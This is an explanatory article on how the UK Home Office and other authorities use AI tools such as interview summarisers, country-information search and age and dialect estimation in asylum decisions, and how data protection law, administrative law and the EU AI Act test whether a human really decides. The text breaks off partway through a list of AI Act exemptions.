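# Human review of AI decision support in asylum decisions: what the requirement means, how it is written, tested and enforced

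## How an asylum claim is decided and what a human in the loop is

An asylum claim is a request for a state's protection by someone who says they cannot safely go home. In most countries an official decides the claim first, and a court or tribunal considers it only if the applicant appeals. Some governments now give these officials AI tools that summarise interviews, search reports on the applicant's country, sort cases or produce evidence. These governments say that a human still decides. To judge that statement, we need to know what the official decides, from which papers, and when the software is used on them. Britain is a useful example because its interior ministry, the Home Office, has published an evaluation of two such tools.

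### The legal question

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. The person must also be unable to get that country's protection, or unwilling to seek it because of that fear. Someone who does not meet this definition may still get protection if return would expose them to a real risk of serious harm, such as execution, torture or, for civilians in an armed conflict, indiscriminate violence. The EU calls this subsidiary protection, and the UK calls it humanitarian protection.

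A caseworker (the official who examines the claim and takes the first decision; the Home Office term is "decision-maker") has to predict what would happen to one person in a country that the caseworker may never have visited, often with no witness except the applicant. Most of the work is judging credibility (whether to believe the applicant's account) and risk (what would happen on return if the account is true). For claims made in Britain since June 2022, the standards of proof differ. The caseworker first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant really has, for example, the political opinion they claim and fears persecution for it, and then decides only whether persecution on return is reasonably likely. The stricter standard therefore applies to the applicant's own account, which is the part of the file that an interview summary condenses.

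### From the claim to the appeal

The determining authority is the public body responsible for first decisions on asylum claims. In Britain, this is the Home Office. *Regular procedure* (Lenegan, 2026), a chapter of the Asylum Information Database's report on the United Kingdom, describes how a claim moves through the Home Office.

After registration, an officer holds a screening interview to establish who the applicant is, how they travelled and, briefly, why they are claiming, and puts a record of it on the file. A caseworker then holds the substantive interview about the whole claim, usually by video. The Home Office provides an interpreter if the applicant needs one. A lawyer may attend, but few do because public funding does not cover this for most adults. The Home Office can skip the substantive interview if the evidence already supports a grant, and in 2023 it did so for many applicants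 from countries such as Afghanistan, Eritrea and Syria. Otherwise, the interview produces a transcript, normally with an audio recording that the Home Office must send to the applicant.

After the interview, the claim is handled on paper. The caseworker who decides it is not always the one who conducted the interview, and Lenegan reports that the two are increasingly likely to work in different regions as casework units specialise. A caseworker who did not conduct the interview has never met the applicant and knows them from the transcript.

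The caseworker reads the transcript alongside country information, official reports on conditions in the applicant's country. In Britain these are mainly the Home Office's own Country Policy and Information Notes. The caseworker uses them to judge, for example, whether the police there arrest members of a given party, whether they would protect someone from a gang, and whether the applicant could live safely in another city. The answers affect the assessment of both risk and credibility, since an account that fits known conditions is easier to believe. The caseworker then writes the decision, either a grant or a refusal with reasons.

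A refused applicant has 14 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge can hear the applicant in person, admit evidence that the caseworker never had and make new findings of fact. Further appeals are limited to points of law. According to the Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026), a bill that passed its third reading in November 2026 would eventually replace the First-tier Tribunal with an independent appeals body.

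Officials working without AI already make many mistakes in this process. Home Office quality checks in 2024 found that only 52% of decisions met the department's own standards, and the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025 had significant errors or failed outright. Judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5% of them. Some of the problems start in the interview. When UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, examined 60 British interviews, the full basis of the claim was still unclear at the end of 19, and caseworkers decided many of those claims anyway. Lenegan collects all these figures, which set a low standard for an AI tool to beat. But a summary can't supply a fact that the interviewer failed to ask about, and a caseworker who reads only a tidy summary is less likely to notice the gap than one who has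 read the muddled exchange.

### Why authorities want the tools

Britain has two asylum queues, one for first decisions and one for appeals (Migration Observatory, *The UK's asylum backlog*, 2026). In July 2024, nearly 119,000 people were waiting for a first decision, by the Home Office's count. The department was then piloting its two tools, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that searches country information and summarises what it finds.

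The reasons it gave were about the effort of reading. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), and the mental load on caseworkers is high. Caseworkers who return to a case after weeks have to learn it again. Finding the right passage of country information is also slow, especially for new staff. In the pilots, caseworkers with the summary tool read a transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, which implies roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. Those with the search tool saved 37 minutes a case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. These figures are rough, because the caseworkers logged their own times and the Home Office chose the units by availability, but it is quite believable that a one-page summary is quicker to read than a long transcript.

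The queue is a weaker reason than it was, because the number of people waiting for a first decision had fallen to about 41,000 by November 2026, a level last seen in 2019. The appeals queue, however, has grown. It held between 5,000 and 7,000 cases for several years but reached a record 90,341 at the end of June 2026, according to Ministry of Justice figures reported in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026). Much of that growth comes from the many decisions the Home Office made in 2023 to clear its queue for first decisions. Poor refusals may also account for some of it. In the last quarter of 2025, 42% of the appeals that the tribunal closed ended in withdrawal, the great majority because the Home Office had withdrawn its refusal. Saving half an hour on a first decision is of little use if the refusal then spends a year in the tribunal and returns to the Home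 Office.

### In the loop, on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must act on each case before an automated output can take effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in on exceptions. Software that recommends a queue for each new claim and waits for an officer to confirm it has a human in the loop. If the same software moved claims into queues by itself and a manager looked only at the ones it flagged, the manager would be on the loop. An office can use both arrangements at different stages of the same claim.

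Some use the phrase less strictly. *Humans in the loop*, a scholarly editorial by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, applies it to any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into an automated system at strategic points. The Home Office uses it for a limit on the software. In *Asylum*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Norris (2026) said that the "Human in the Loop" principle makes it impossible for caseworkers to decide a claim with the summary tool, which is an aid to casework, and that they must read all the evidence before deciding.

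These definitions specify where the person stands in the procedure, but not whether the person makes any difference to the result. An output is advisory if the official can and does reach a different result on the merits, and decisive if the result in practice follows from the output, whoever signs the decision. EU data protection authorities drew this distinction years ago for decisions "based solely" on automated processing, which European law restricts. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes guidelines under which a decision is still solely automated if an official routinely applies automatically generated profiles with no actual influence on the result.

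Whether an output is advisory thus depends on how an office works and cannot be determined from the software alone. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal power to override the category, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The case appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. The paper says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and supervise it accordingly.

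### How an omission becomes a refusal

The Polish algorithm at least produced a category that an adviser could dispute. A summary may do harm even though it contains no verdict, as a hypothetical asylum claim shows.

A bus driver claims asylum. Most of his 54-page interview transcript concerns a moneylender whose men beat him over a debt. On page 41, while answering a question about something else, he mentions that a police officer phoned him, named his trade union and told him to stop organising if he wanted to live. A language model condenses the transcript into a one-page summary that includes the moneylender but omits the phone call.

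The caseworker was not at the interview and begins with the summary. She searches the country information for violence by moneylenders, learns that the police investigate such gangs and that debtors can usually move to another city, and drafts a refusal on those two grounds. Both are reasonable for the claim as summarised, but the phone call missing from the summary makes them unreliable. The police can hardly protect him if the threat comes from them, and they may find him in the other city. The call also brings in political opinion, one of the Convention's reasons for persecution, which a private debt would not ordinarily do. She reasons out, writes and signs the decision herself, but the summary had already shaped it by guiding what she searched for.

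The caseworker could have disagreed with a recommendation to refuse, but an omission gives her nothing to disagree with, and a log of overrides won't record it. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* similarly argues that both real tools can filter, reframe or omit facts that matter to the decision, because they generate new text. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but the Home Office's own evidence supports this point. Specialists who checked the pilot summaries found 9% of them inaccurate or incomplete. They removed those summaries before any caseworker could use them, which was a sensible precaution with live claims but meant the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have caught the errors.

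The duty to read all the evidence protects the bus driver, because a caseworker who reads page 41 attentively will find the call. In the pilot, however, caseworkers saved time by spending less of it reviewing transcripts. They may still have read everything, since a reader who already knows the outline of a story can follow it faster. But she will also be reading for the story she expects, and could easily skim over a passing remark on page 41.

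Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. Researchers usually distinguish two forms: acting on a wrong output, and missing something because the system did not point to it. The bus driver's caseworker makes the second error. People can make either error without being lazy, and expertise does not reliably prevent them. In an experiment that the EDPS cites, radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The pilot provides little evidence about automation bias. The Home Office asked caseworkers in interviews whether the summaries had influenced their decisions, and none felt that they had, but a caseworker who had overlooked page 41 would give the same answer in good faith.

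The caseworker's presence in the procedure shows little about whether a human really makes the decision. For that, she needs the skill and authority to reach a different result, the transcript as well as the summary, and some reason to suspect that the two differ. Her employer has to give her the hours to read 54 pages and must not penalise her for the time this takes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns requirements of this kind into a list that an office can tick off, but warns that oversight is no "silver bullet". A government that says a human decides is claiming that all these conditions are met, which may be true in one office and false in another.

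## Finding where the tool enters the case

An inspector or a lawyer can check a government's claim that a human decides by starting with the software and following its outputs through the file. For each output, they need to know what the caseworker sees, what they can no longer see, and which later step relies on it.

Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) cites *Karanakaran*, an English Court of Appeal judgment which requires the person deciding an asylum claim to take everything material into account and give each item "the weight, great or little, due to it". A summary leaves out items that seem minor before the caseworker has weighed them, so she can meet this duty only by going back to the full record.

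Outputs come in five kinds:

- new text, such as a summary or the answer to a search
- evidence, such as an estimate of the applicant's age or dialect
- a route or priority, which determines who handles the claim and when
- a recommendation
- a decision

The kind of output depends on how the office uses it as well as on the software. An age estimate is evidence if an officer weighs it against other signs of age, but it is a routing decision if the office sends everyone with an estimate above 20 to the adult unit.

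### Start from the files

An office's own list of its tools may be incomplete. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, gives two examples from Britain, where he is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. The Home Office told his inspectors that it was not using any streamlined process for granting asylum, but they found one in 11 of the 102 adult cases they examined, many with no minute to explain the decision. (The department replied that the reasons were in another part of its casework system, and that adult units had stopped using the process in August 2025.)

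The other example is chatbots. The Home Office doesn't permit caseworkers to use Microsoft's Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but the inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the inspectorate's survey of caseworkers in the summer of 2025, 38 of 252 said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviewing or deciding. Some of those uses may have been harmless, but an unapproved chatbot is particularly hard to trace because the case file may contain neither the question nor the answer. Anyone mapping the tools should therefore read a sample of finished cases and ask the caseworkers what they had open on their screens.

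### New text: the interview summary

Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), the Home Office tool that condenses interview transcripts, began operating on 27 April 2026, according to Norris. The department says only that ACS uses a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned from a vast amount of earlier text. Open Rights Group identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024 and running on Microsoft's Azure platform. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that no published government document names the model.

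The model receives the transcript together with a prompt, a written instruction that specifies what to extract and how to set it out. The prompt matters because someone had to decide which facts a summary of an asylum claim should contain, and the Home Office has refused to publish the prompt. The department says that ACS "does not learn and change based on user interaction", but Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that Microsoft regularly replaces model versions and that a small change to a prompt can alter the output considerably. A model that learns nothing from its users will still produce different summaries after an update, so anyone tracing an error needs to know which version and which prompt produced the summary.

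The caseworker sees a short summary of the claim, which in the pilot had no references to the transcript. She can't see what the model left out or how the applicant came to mention each fact. An applicant who describes an assault only when the interviewer asks about it a third time may have been ashamed to mention it, or may have been inventing it. A summary may include only the assault and omit the three questions and the hesitation recorded in the transcript.

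The legal opinion lists several ways such summaries go wrong. Language models can neglect the middle of a long text, misjudge which facts are relevant, misread an ambiguous word or miss what a speaker implies. They can be less accurate about cultures that English-language texts rarely describe, and they sometimes invent things. The opinion takes these points from research on language models in general, including a study of short stories. The Home Office has not published which kinds of error its specialists found in ACS summaries. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it doesn't show how often ACS makes each mistake.

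The transcript itself has gaps. Tuckett's inspectors found interviewers asking applicants to keep their answers short when interviews were allotted two hours. The Home Office says it has allowed up to three hours since November 2024. Between October 2024 and June 2025, almost 18% of completed interviews needed a further one, and some units instead wrote to applicants for the missing facts. In these cases the applicant's account is spread over several documents. The Home Office describes the tool's input as interview transcripts, so the summary may leave out written replies and medical reports. A tracer should check whether the summary covers the second interview as well as the first.

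How much the omission matters depends on how well the caseworker reading the summary knows the applicant's account. In the inspectorate's survey, 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the official who interviews the applicant also decides the claim. A caseworker who heard the account a few days ago may well notice that something is missing, but one who returns to it after two months or inherits the file from a colleague is less likely to. Inherited files can't be rare, since caseworkers were leaving at an annual rate of 42% in the year to May 2025.

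The search for country information and the draft decision can both depend on the summary, as in the bus driver's case. The caseworker must still read all the evidence, but *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) notes that no rule requires her to compare the tool's output with its source. Comparing the two documents is a stronger safeguard than only reading both.

### New text: the country search

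Asylum Policy Search (APS), the other Home Office tool, is a chat window where the caseworker types a question and receives a written answer. The answers are based on Country Policy and Information Notes and, according to the pilot evaluation, on the department's responses to individual requests for country information. APS reached all asylum decision-making units by July 2025. According to Open Rights Group, it also runs on GPT-4o. The inspectors found that its effectiveness and reliability "varied".

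An answer from APS is at least two steps from the original evidence, because a country note condenses reports by journalists, human rights groups and governments, and APS condenses the note. Open Rights Group calls the result "summaries of summaries" and says the notes are slow to update. A note might report that police in the capital usually act on complaints, but also that two sources disagree and that the evidence is a year old. If the answer includes only the first statement, the caseworker doesn't see the reasons to doubt it.

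APS seems to give references, though the group's legal opinion assumes that, like ACS in the pilot, it gives none. In the Home Office pilot, users said APS had given them sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. The department also says caseworkers must open the full country note before relying on it, so APS gives them a much better chance of finding an error than ACS does.

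References do not help if the caseworker asks the wrong question, as the bus driver's caseworker did when she searched only for moneylenders. Someone checking the answer against the country note would find nothing wrong with it.

APS can also affect the claim before there is a transcript. Caseworkers in the pilot used it to prepare for interviews as well as to write decisions. An APS answer that describes one kind of danger in a country will prompt questions about that danger. If it omits another, the interviewer may never ask about it, and the transcript will not show what the applicant would have said. A map that places APS only at the writing of the decision therefore leaves out its effect on the interview.

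Norris said in April 2026 specialists were still testing APS, but by August his successor had confirmed that testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Caseworkers still use the tool.

### Evidence about the applicant

Some tools produce a new fact about the applicant, or what looks like one. The UK Home Office plans to give immigration officers facial age estimation software from 2027, for use on people who say they are children but whom officers suspect of being adults. The Week's *The UK’s AI experiment on children seeking asylum* explains that developers train the software on millions of photographs of people of known age, and it learns which patterns in skin texture, lines around the eyes, bone structure and soft tissue go with which ages. From a new photograph, it produces a probability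 distribution over possible ages, which might show that the person is most likely between 17 and 21.

That range covers both possible answers to the legal question of whether the person is under 18. If the officer's screen shows only the most likely age, say 19, the officer cannot see that 17 was almost as likely. Nor can anyone ask the software to explain its estimate, as they could ask a social worker who had interviewed the person.

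An audit by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that the technology classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults. A leaked report that the Home Office had tried to withhold found the tool least accurate for people from countries such as Eritrea and Sudan, with an average error of 4.6 years for girls from sub-Saharan Africa. An error of that size would class a 14-year-old girl as an adult. The department calls the tool "an additional source of information" that does not overrule human judgment. But officers will turn to it when they are unsure, and will then have little basis of their own for rejecting its estimate.

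The age finding affects later stages of the case. The Home Office has separate teams for unaccompanied children, so a child whom an officer mistakes for an adult goes to the wrong team and loses the legal protections for children. A caseworker who thinks the applicant lied about her age may also doubt the rest of her account.

Germany's determining authority, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, began introducing tools of this kind in 2017, mainly to check where applicants without papers come from. For dialect recognition, the applicant speaks into a telephone for a couple of minutes, often describing a picture, and the software calculates how closely the speech matches various languages and dialects. The caseworker receives a list of percentages, but not the features of the speech that produced them. German officials put the error rate in the first years at 15% to 20%.

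Even at the lower error rate, most of the applicants the software contradicts can be telling the truth. Suppose that 1,000 applicants say they come from Syria and 960 of them are telling the truth. If the software is wrong 15% of the time in both directions, it contradicts 144 of the honest applicants and 34 of the 40 dishonest ones. About four in five of the people it contradicts are honest. A caseworker who treats a mismatch as strong evidence of lying will usually be mistaken, even though the tool is right 85% of the time.

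The Office's name transliteration tool converts a name from Arabic script into a standard Latin spelling, which officials then use to search databases. It can also suggest a region of origin. It did much worse with names from the Maghreb, where people often use French spellings. A wrong spelling is easy to overlook, because the caseworker sees only that a search found no earlier record. The third tool reads an applicant's phone and produces a report on details such as the country codes of calls, the languages of messages and the places where the owner took photographs. The report condenses thousands of pieces of data into a few charts, which can't show that a cousin used the phone for a year or that the applicant bought it second-hand in Turkey. Germany's Federal Administrative Court restricted this reading of phones in 2023. These descriptions concern the tools' early years, so anyone dealing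 with a German case needs the Office's current error rates and rules. Britain may have a similar practice, since Open Rights Group lists checks of new arrivals' phones among the Home Office's uses of AI, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

Other tools compare one applicant's account with those of other people. The Dutch immigration service's Case Matcher searches earlier files for text similar to that in the current file. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI systems has listed Asylum Text Analytics, which scans the written narratives in asylum applications for shared language that might indicate plagiarism. Both descriptions are a few years old, and either agency may have changed or withdrawn its tool since.

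Two honest accounts may match because the applicants used the same lawyer or interpreter, or because soldiers attacked their village on the same night. A caseworker who sees only the matching passages can't judge whether the match is innocent without knowing how often honest accounts resemble each other. She can use the match to decide similar cases consistently, or she can use it as evidence about credibility and conclude that the applicant borrowed a story. The match also affects routing if the office automatically sends matched claims to a fraud unit.

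### Routes, recommendations and decisions

A claim's route or priority seldom appears in the reasons for a decision. The route affects how long the claim waits, which specialist unit handles it and sometimes what kind of interview the applicant gets. A caseworker can decide every claim in her own queue correctly without seeing those that the system ranked lower or sent elsewhere. The effect of prioritising claims can be large even when people set the rule without software. From July 2024, the Home Office gave priority to applicants living on its financial support or in its accommodation, to reduce the cost of hotels. Tuckett's inspectors noted that this may have left fewer staff for other groups, including unsupported applicants from countries whose nationals usually receive asylum.

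The best British examples of tools that make recommendations come from immigration enforcement rather than asylum decisions. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* describes two, drawing on a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International to the data protection regulator. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) applies "business rules" to people who could face detention or removal. It both ranks their cases and recommends what to do with them. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool calculates a "harm score" for people on immigration bail and recommends whether they should keep a GPS ankle tag or change to a device they don't wear. Officials used it in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, about 21 a day.

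An official who receives a recommendation at least knows there is something to accept or reject. But she may not see how the system weighed the facts, which rule produced the result, or how close the case came to the opposite result. If the threshold is 60, a score of 61 can lead to the same recommendation as a score of 95. She signs next, and the recommendation then takes effect.

When the tool makes the decision, its output takes effect without anyone examining the case, as when Canada's visa system decides part of some routine applications. A caseworker sees the result afterwards or not at all, and the first person to read the file may be the one who hears the appeal. The published descriptions of ACS and APS don't suggest that either works this way. But a recommendation can become a decision in practice without any change to the software, as in the Polish job centres where managers forbade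 staff to override the tool's recommendations.

### One claim, three tools

The kinds of output can combine in a single claim. In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a 16-year-old girl reaches Britain from sub-Saharan Africa without papers. Her father has promised her in marriage to a militia commander. She fled to the capital, where a man she calls "uncle" hid her for two nights, then asked her to leave because the commander's men had come looking for her. The man is her father's former workmate. In her language, "uncle" is a polite word for any older man.

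Facial age estimation gives an applicant's most likely age as 20, and her claim goes to an adult unit. The caseworker prepares for the interview with Asylum Policy Search (APS), reads the Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summary afterwards and uses APS again while drafting the decision. The caseworker refuses the claim because she finds that the applicant could live safely with her uncle in the capital.

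| Step | What the tool or official produces | What the next person works from | Error that could enter unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Age estimate of 20 (evidence) | The estimate and the officer's own impression | The estimate is four years too high, and the officer has seen it before forming an impression |
| Allocation | Transfer to an adult unit (route) | A file that describes her as an adult | Nobody considers her age again |
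| Preparation | APS answer about forced marriage (new text) | A list of questions about her father | The answer omits the country note's passage on militias, so the interviewer does not ask about them |
| Interview | Transcript, through an interpreter | The written words | "Uncle" loses its polite meaning, and time runs out before anyone asks who he is |
| Summary | ACS text: "stayed with her uncle in the capital" (new text) | A short account of the claim | The summary omits his request that she leave, and why he made it |
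| Search | APS answer about women with relatives in the capital (new text) | A paragraph with a reference | The answer is accurate, but the question was wrong |
| Decision | Refusal letter, written by the caseworker | Reasons that fit the summary and the country note | The letter looks sound because it has the same gaps as its sources |
| Quality check | A score, if the case is in the sample | The letter and the file | The assessor asks whether the caseworker considered the documents, not whether the summary was accurate |

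None of the three tools recommended a refusal. The error in the applicant's age estimate was smaller than the average for girls from her region, the summary repeated a word she had used, and the second search answer matched the country note. The caseworker could have found the problem with the uncle by reading the transcript's account of him and asking why he had sent the girl away. She was less likely to find the mistake about the girl's age, because every paper on her desk described the applicant as an adult. The last check, routine sampling, is also unlikely to help, because the Home Office's target is to sample 2% of decisions.

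If the girl appeals, a judge can ask her who the uncle is, but the judge may also have used software to prepare for the hearing. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot for case outlines, timelines, summaries of the evidence and lists of the disputed issues, though not for analysis. A list drawn from the refusal letter would probably include whether she can live with her uncle and omit the question of whether he is her uncle.

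## Testing whether the tool only advises

When a government calls a tool advisory, it is making a claim about how its officials use the tool, and a lawyer can check that claim against four sets of rules. The EU's data protection law and the UK's version of it restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act classifies tools by risk according to their purpose. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, requires the official who holds a power to exercise it herself. None of these rules uses the words "advisory" and "decisive", and a tool can pass the test under one set of rules but fail it under another.

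The test cases are an interview summary of the kind that Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) produces, the dialect report that German caseworkers receive, and a hypothetical priority score. The score comes from a program trained on past decisions. The program reads each new registration form, predicts on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the claim is to succeed, and sends every claim below 30 to a fast procedure with a short interview.

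### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Although worded as a right, the article works as a prohibition and applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

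A stricter rule covers sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. An asylum file consists largely of sensitive data, because the Refugee Convention's reasons for persecution overlap heavily with this list.

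The leading case on what counts as a decision is about credit scoring. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Governments say much the same about asylum tools. The data protection regulator for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

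The answer, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, was yes. The judges went through three conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
- It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as reliability or behaviour.
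- It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and the German court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

The score was therefore itself a decision, although a bank still had to act on it. The judges also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap, because the agency could say that it had only done preparatory work and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

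SCHUFA sets no percentage for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, notes that the CJEU took its description of lenders' habits from the German court. Anyone who applies the test to an asylum office therefore has to find out how often decisions follow the tool's output, but that rate alone can mislead. Suppose that dialect reports contradict 200 applicants and caseworkers refuse 190 of them, or 95%, which looks like "almost all cases". If caseworkers would have refused 180 of the same people without seeing the reports, the reports changed few results. If they would have refused only 80, the reports changed the result in more than half of the cases. The CJEU had no comparison of this kind and did not ask for one.

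The SCHUFA judgment fits asylum less neatly than credit. Its argument about the gap in legal protection concerns two organisations, one that calculates and one that decides, whereas an asylum office usually runs the software itself and can explain it. An office might therefore argue that the judgment does not apply to it. That argument looks weak, because the broad reading of "decision" and the point about strong reliance do not depend on the number of organisations, but the judgment does not settle the question.

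Summaries are harder to test than scores. An inspector can count how often a low score leads to a refusal, but the bus driver's summary never recommended refusing him, so there is nothing to count. It also isn't obvious that condensing his words evaluates him. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the judges did not have to consider software that only rewrites what a person has said.

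### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought them into force on 5 February 2026. SCHUFA does not bind British courts because the CJEU decided it after Brexit, but the courts may take it into account.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. Article 22C generally permits solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. EU law still prohibits such decisions by default.

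The change makes less difference to asylum than to most decisions. Article 22B keeps a restriction for sensitive data, so a significant decision based even partly on such data may be solely automated only with explicit consent, or where there is both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. A refusal based on someone's religion or politics will nearly always fall under this restriction. If the caseworker's involvement is not meaningful, the Home Office may therefore be barred from deciding the claim that way.

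Article 22D lets a minister declare, by regulations that Parliament must approve, whether a described kind of case has meaningful human involvement. A government that uses AI tools in asylum decisions could therefore settle the question in its own favour, for example by declaring that an official's signature after opening the file is enough.

The Act also contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An override button that nobody presses would therefore be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated. Parliament worded Article 22A differently, so the natural conclusion is that an unused opportunity isn't enough under that article.

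The details come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives criteria for the person involved. She should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
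- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The list is not exhaustive, and she should apply it to every decision. Spot checks don't count, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement, so the Home Office's routine quality sampling could not meet the requirement. Her involvement must come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system is too early, and entering data for a system that then decides is not enough. The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of what the person did.

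Some of these criteria are hard to meet. A caseworker using a dialect report would need to know how often the software is wrong and for which groups. It is unclear what understanding the "logic" of a large language model's summary would involve, since even the model's developers usually can't explain why it left out a particular sentence. Expecting caseworkers to know the model's typical failures is more realistic.

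The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, reports evidence that organisations already implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, so a "rubber stamp" does not qualify.

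The draft guidance has two gaps that could let a caseworker rely on the summary alone. First, she must take into account the relevant data "on which the decision was based". If she reads only the summary, she has arguably done so, because she based her decision on nothing else. The better reading is that the transcript is relevant whether or not she opened it, but the draft does not say this. Second, in the draft's example of meaningful involvement, a manager reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The example assumes that the clock was right, whereas a caseworker needs to check whether an interview summary is accurate.

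The ICO's definition of a decision may also put a tool outside the test. It defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, "reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A summary isn't obviously a conclusion, so the only apparent decision is the refusal that the caseworker writes herself. A priority score fits the definition better because it is a judgment about the applicant. But in the ICO's view, a system that applies a simple rule set by people is not making a decision of its own. If managers ruled that all claims from three named countries go to the fast procedure, the software that moved the files would fall outside the test.

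The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The earlier guidance stays available until the ICO finalises the new text, which will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in August that the draft was still not final. The firm expects that courts will have to take the code into account, which they need not do with ordinary guidance (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

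### What the AI Act asks about the tool

The EU's AI Act classifies a tool by what its provider (usually the developer) intends it for. High-risk systems are lawful but carry extra duties, including human oversight. For asylum tools, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Point 7 of Annex III lists four high-risk uses in migration, asylum and border control: using lie detectors and similar tools, assessing the risk a person poses, helping an authority examine applications for asylum, visas or residence, and detecting or identifying people. Examining applications includes assessing the reliability of evidence.

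A government cannot avoid this classification by promising that a human decides. The European Commission says so in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. It reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that oversight can't exempt a system from high-risk status because it is a duty that comes with that status. Discussing lie detectors, the Commission adds that their output may sway the official who makes the final decision, because of over-reliance and automation bias.

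The intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help a provider whose other materials promote them. General-purpose language models were not designed for asylum, but some tools are built on them. According to the European Commission, an authority that gives such a tool a high-risk purpose can itself take on the provider's duties. It then also has to classify the tool.

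Article 6(3) of the Act exempts an Annex III system if its task is one of the following. The examples come from the Commission.

- **A narrow procedural task.** Software may put documents into fixed folders such as "medical records" or mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents or labels some of them less useful.
- **Improving the result of finished human work.** Software may correct the grammar of a decision after the official has made it, but it may not add reasons.
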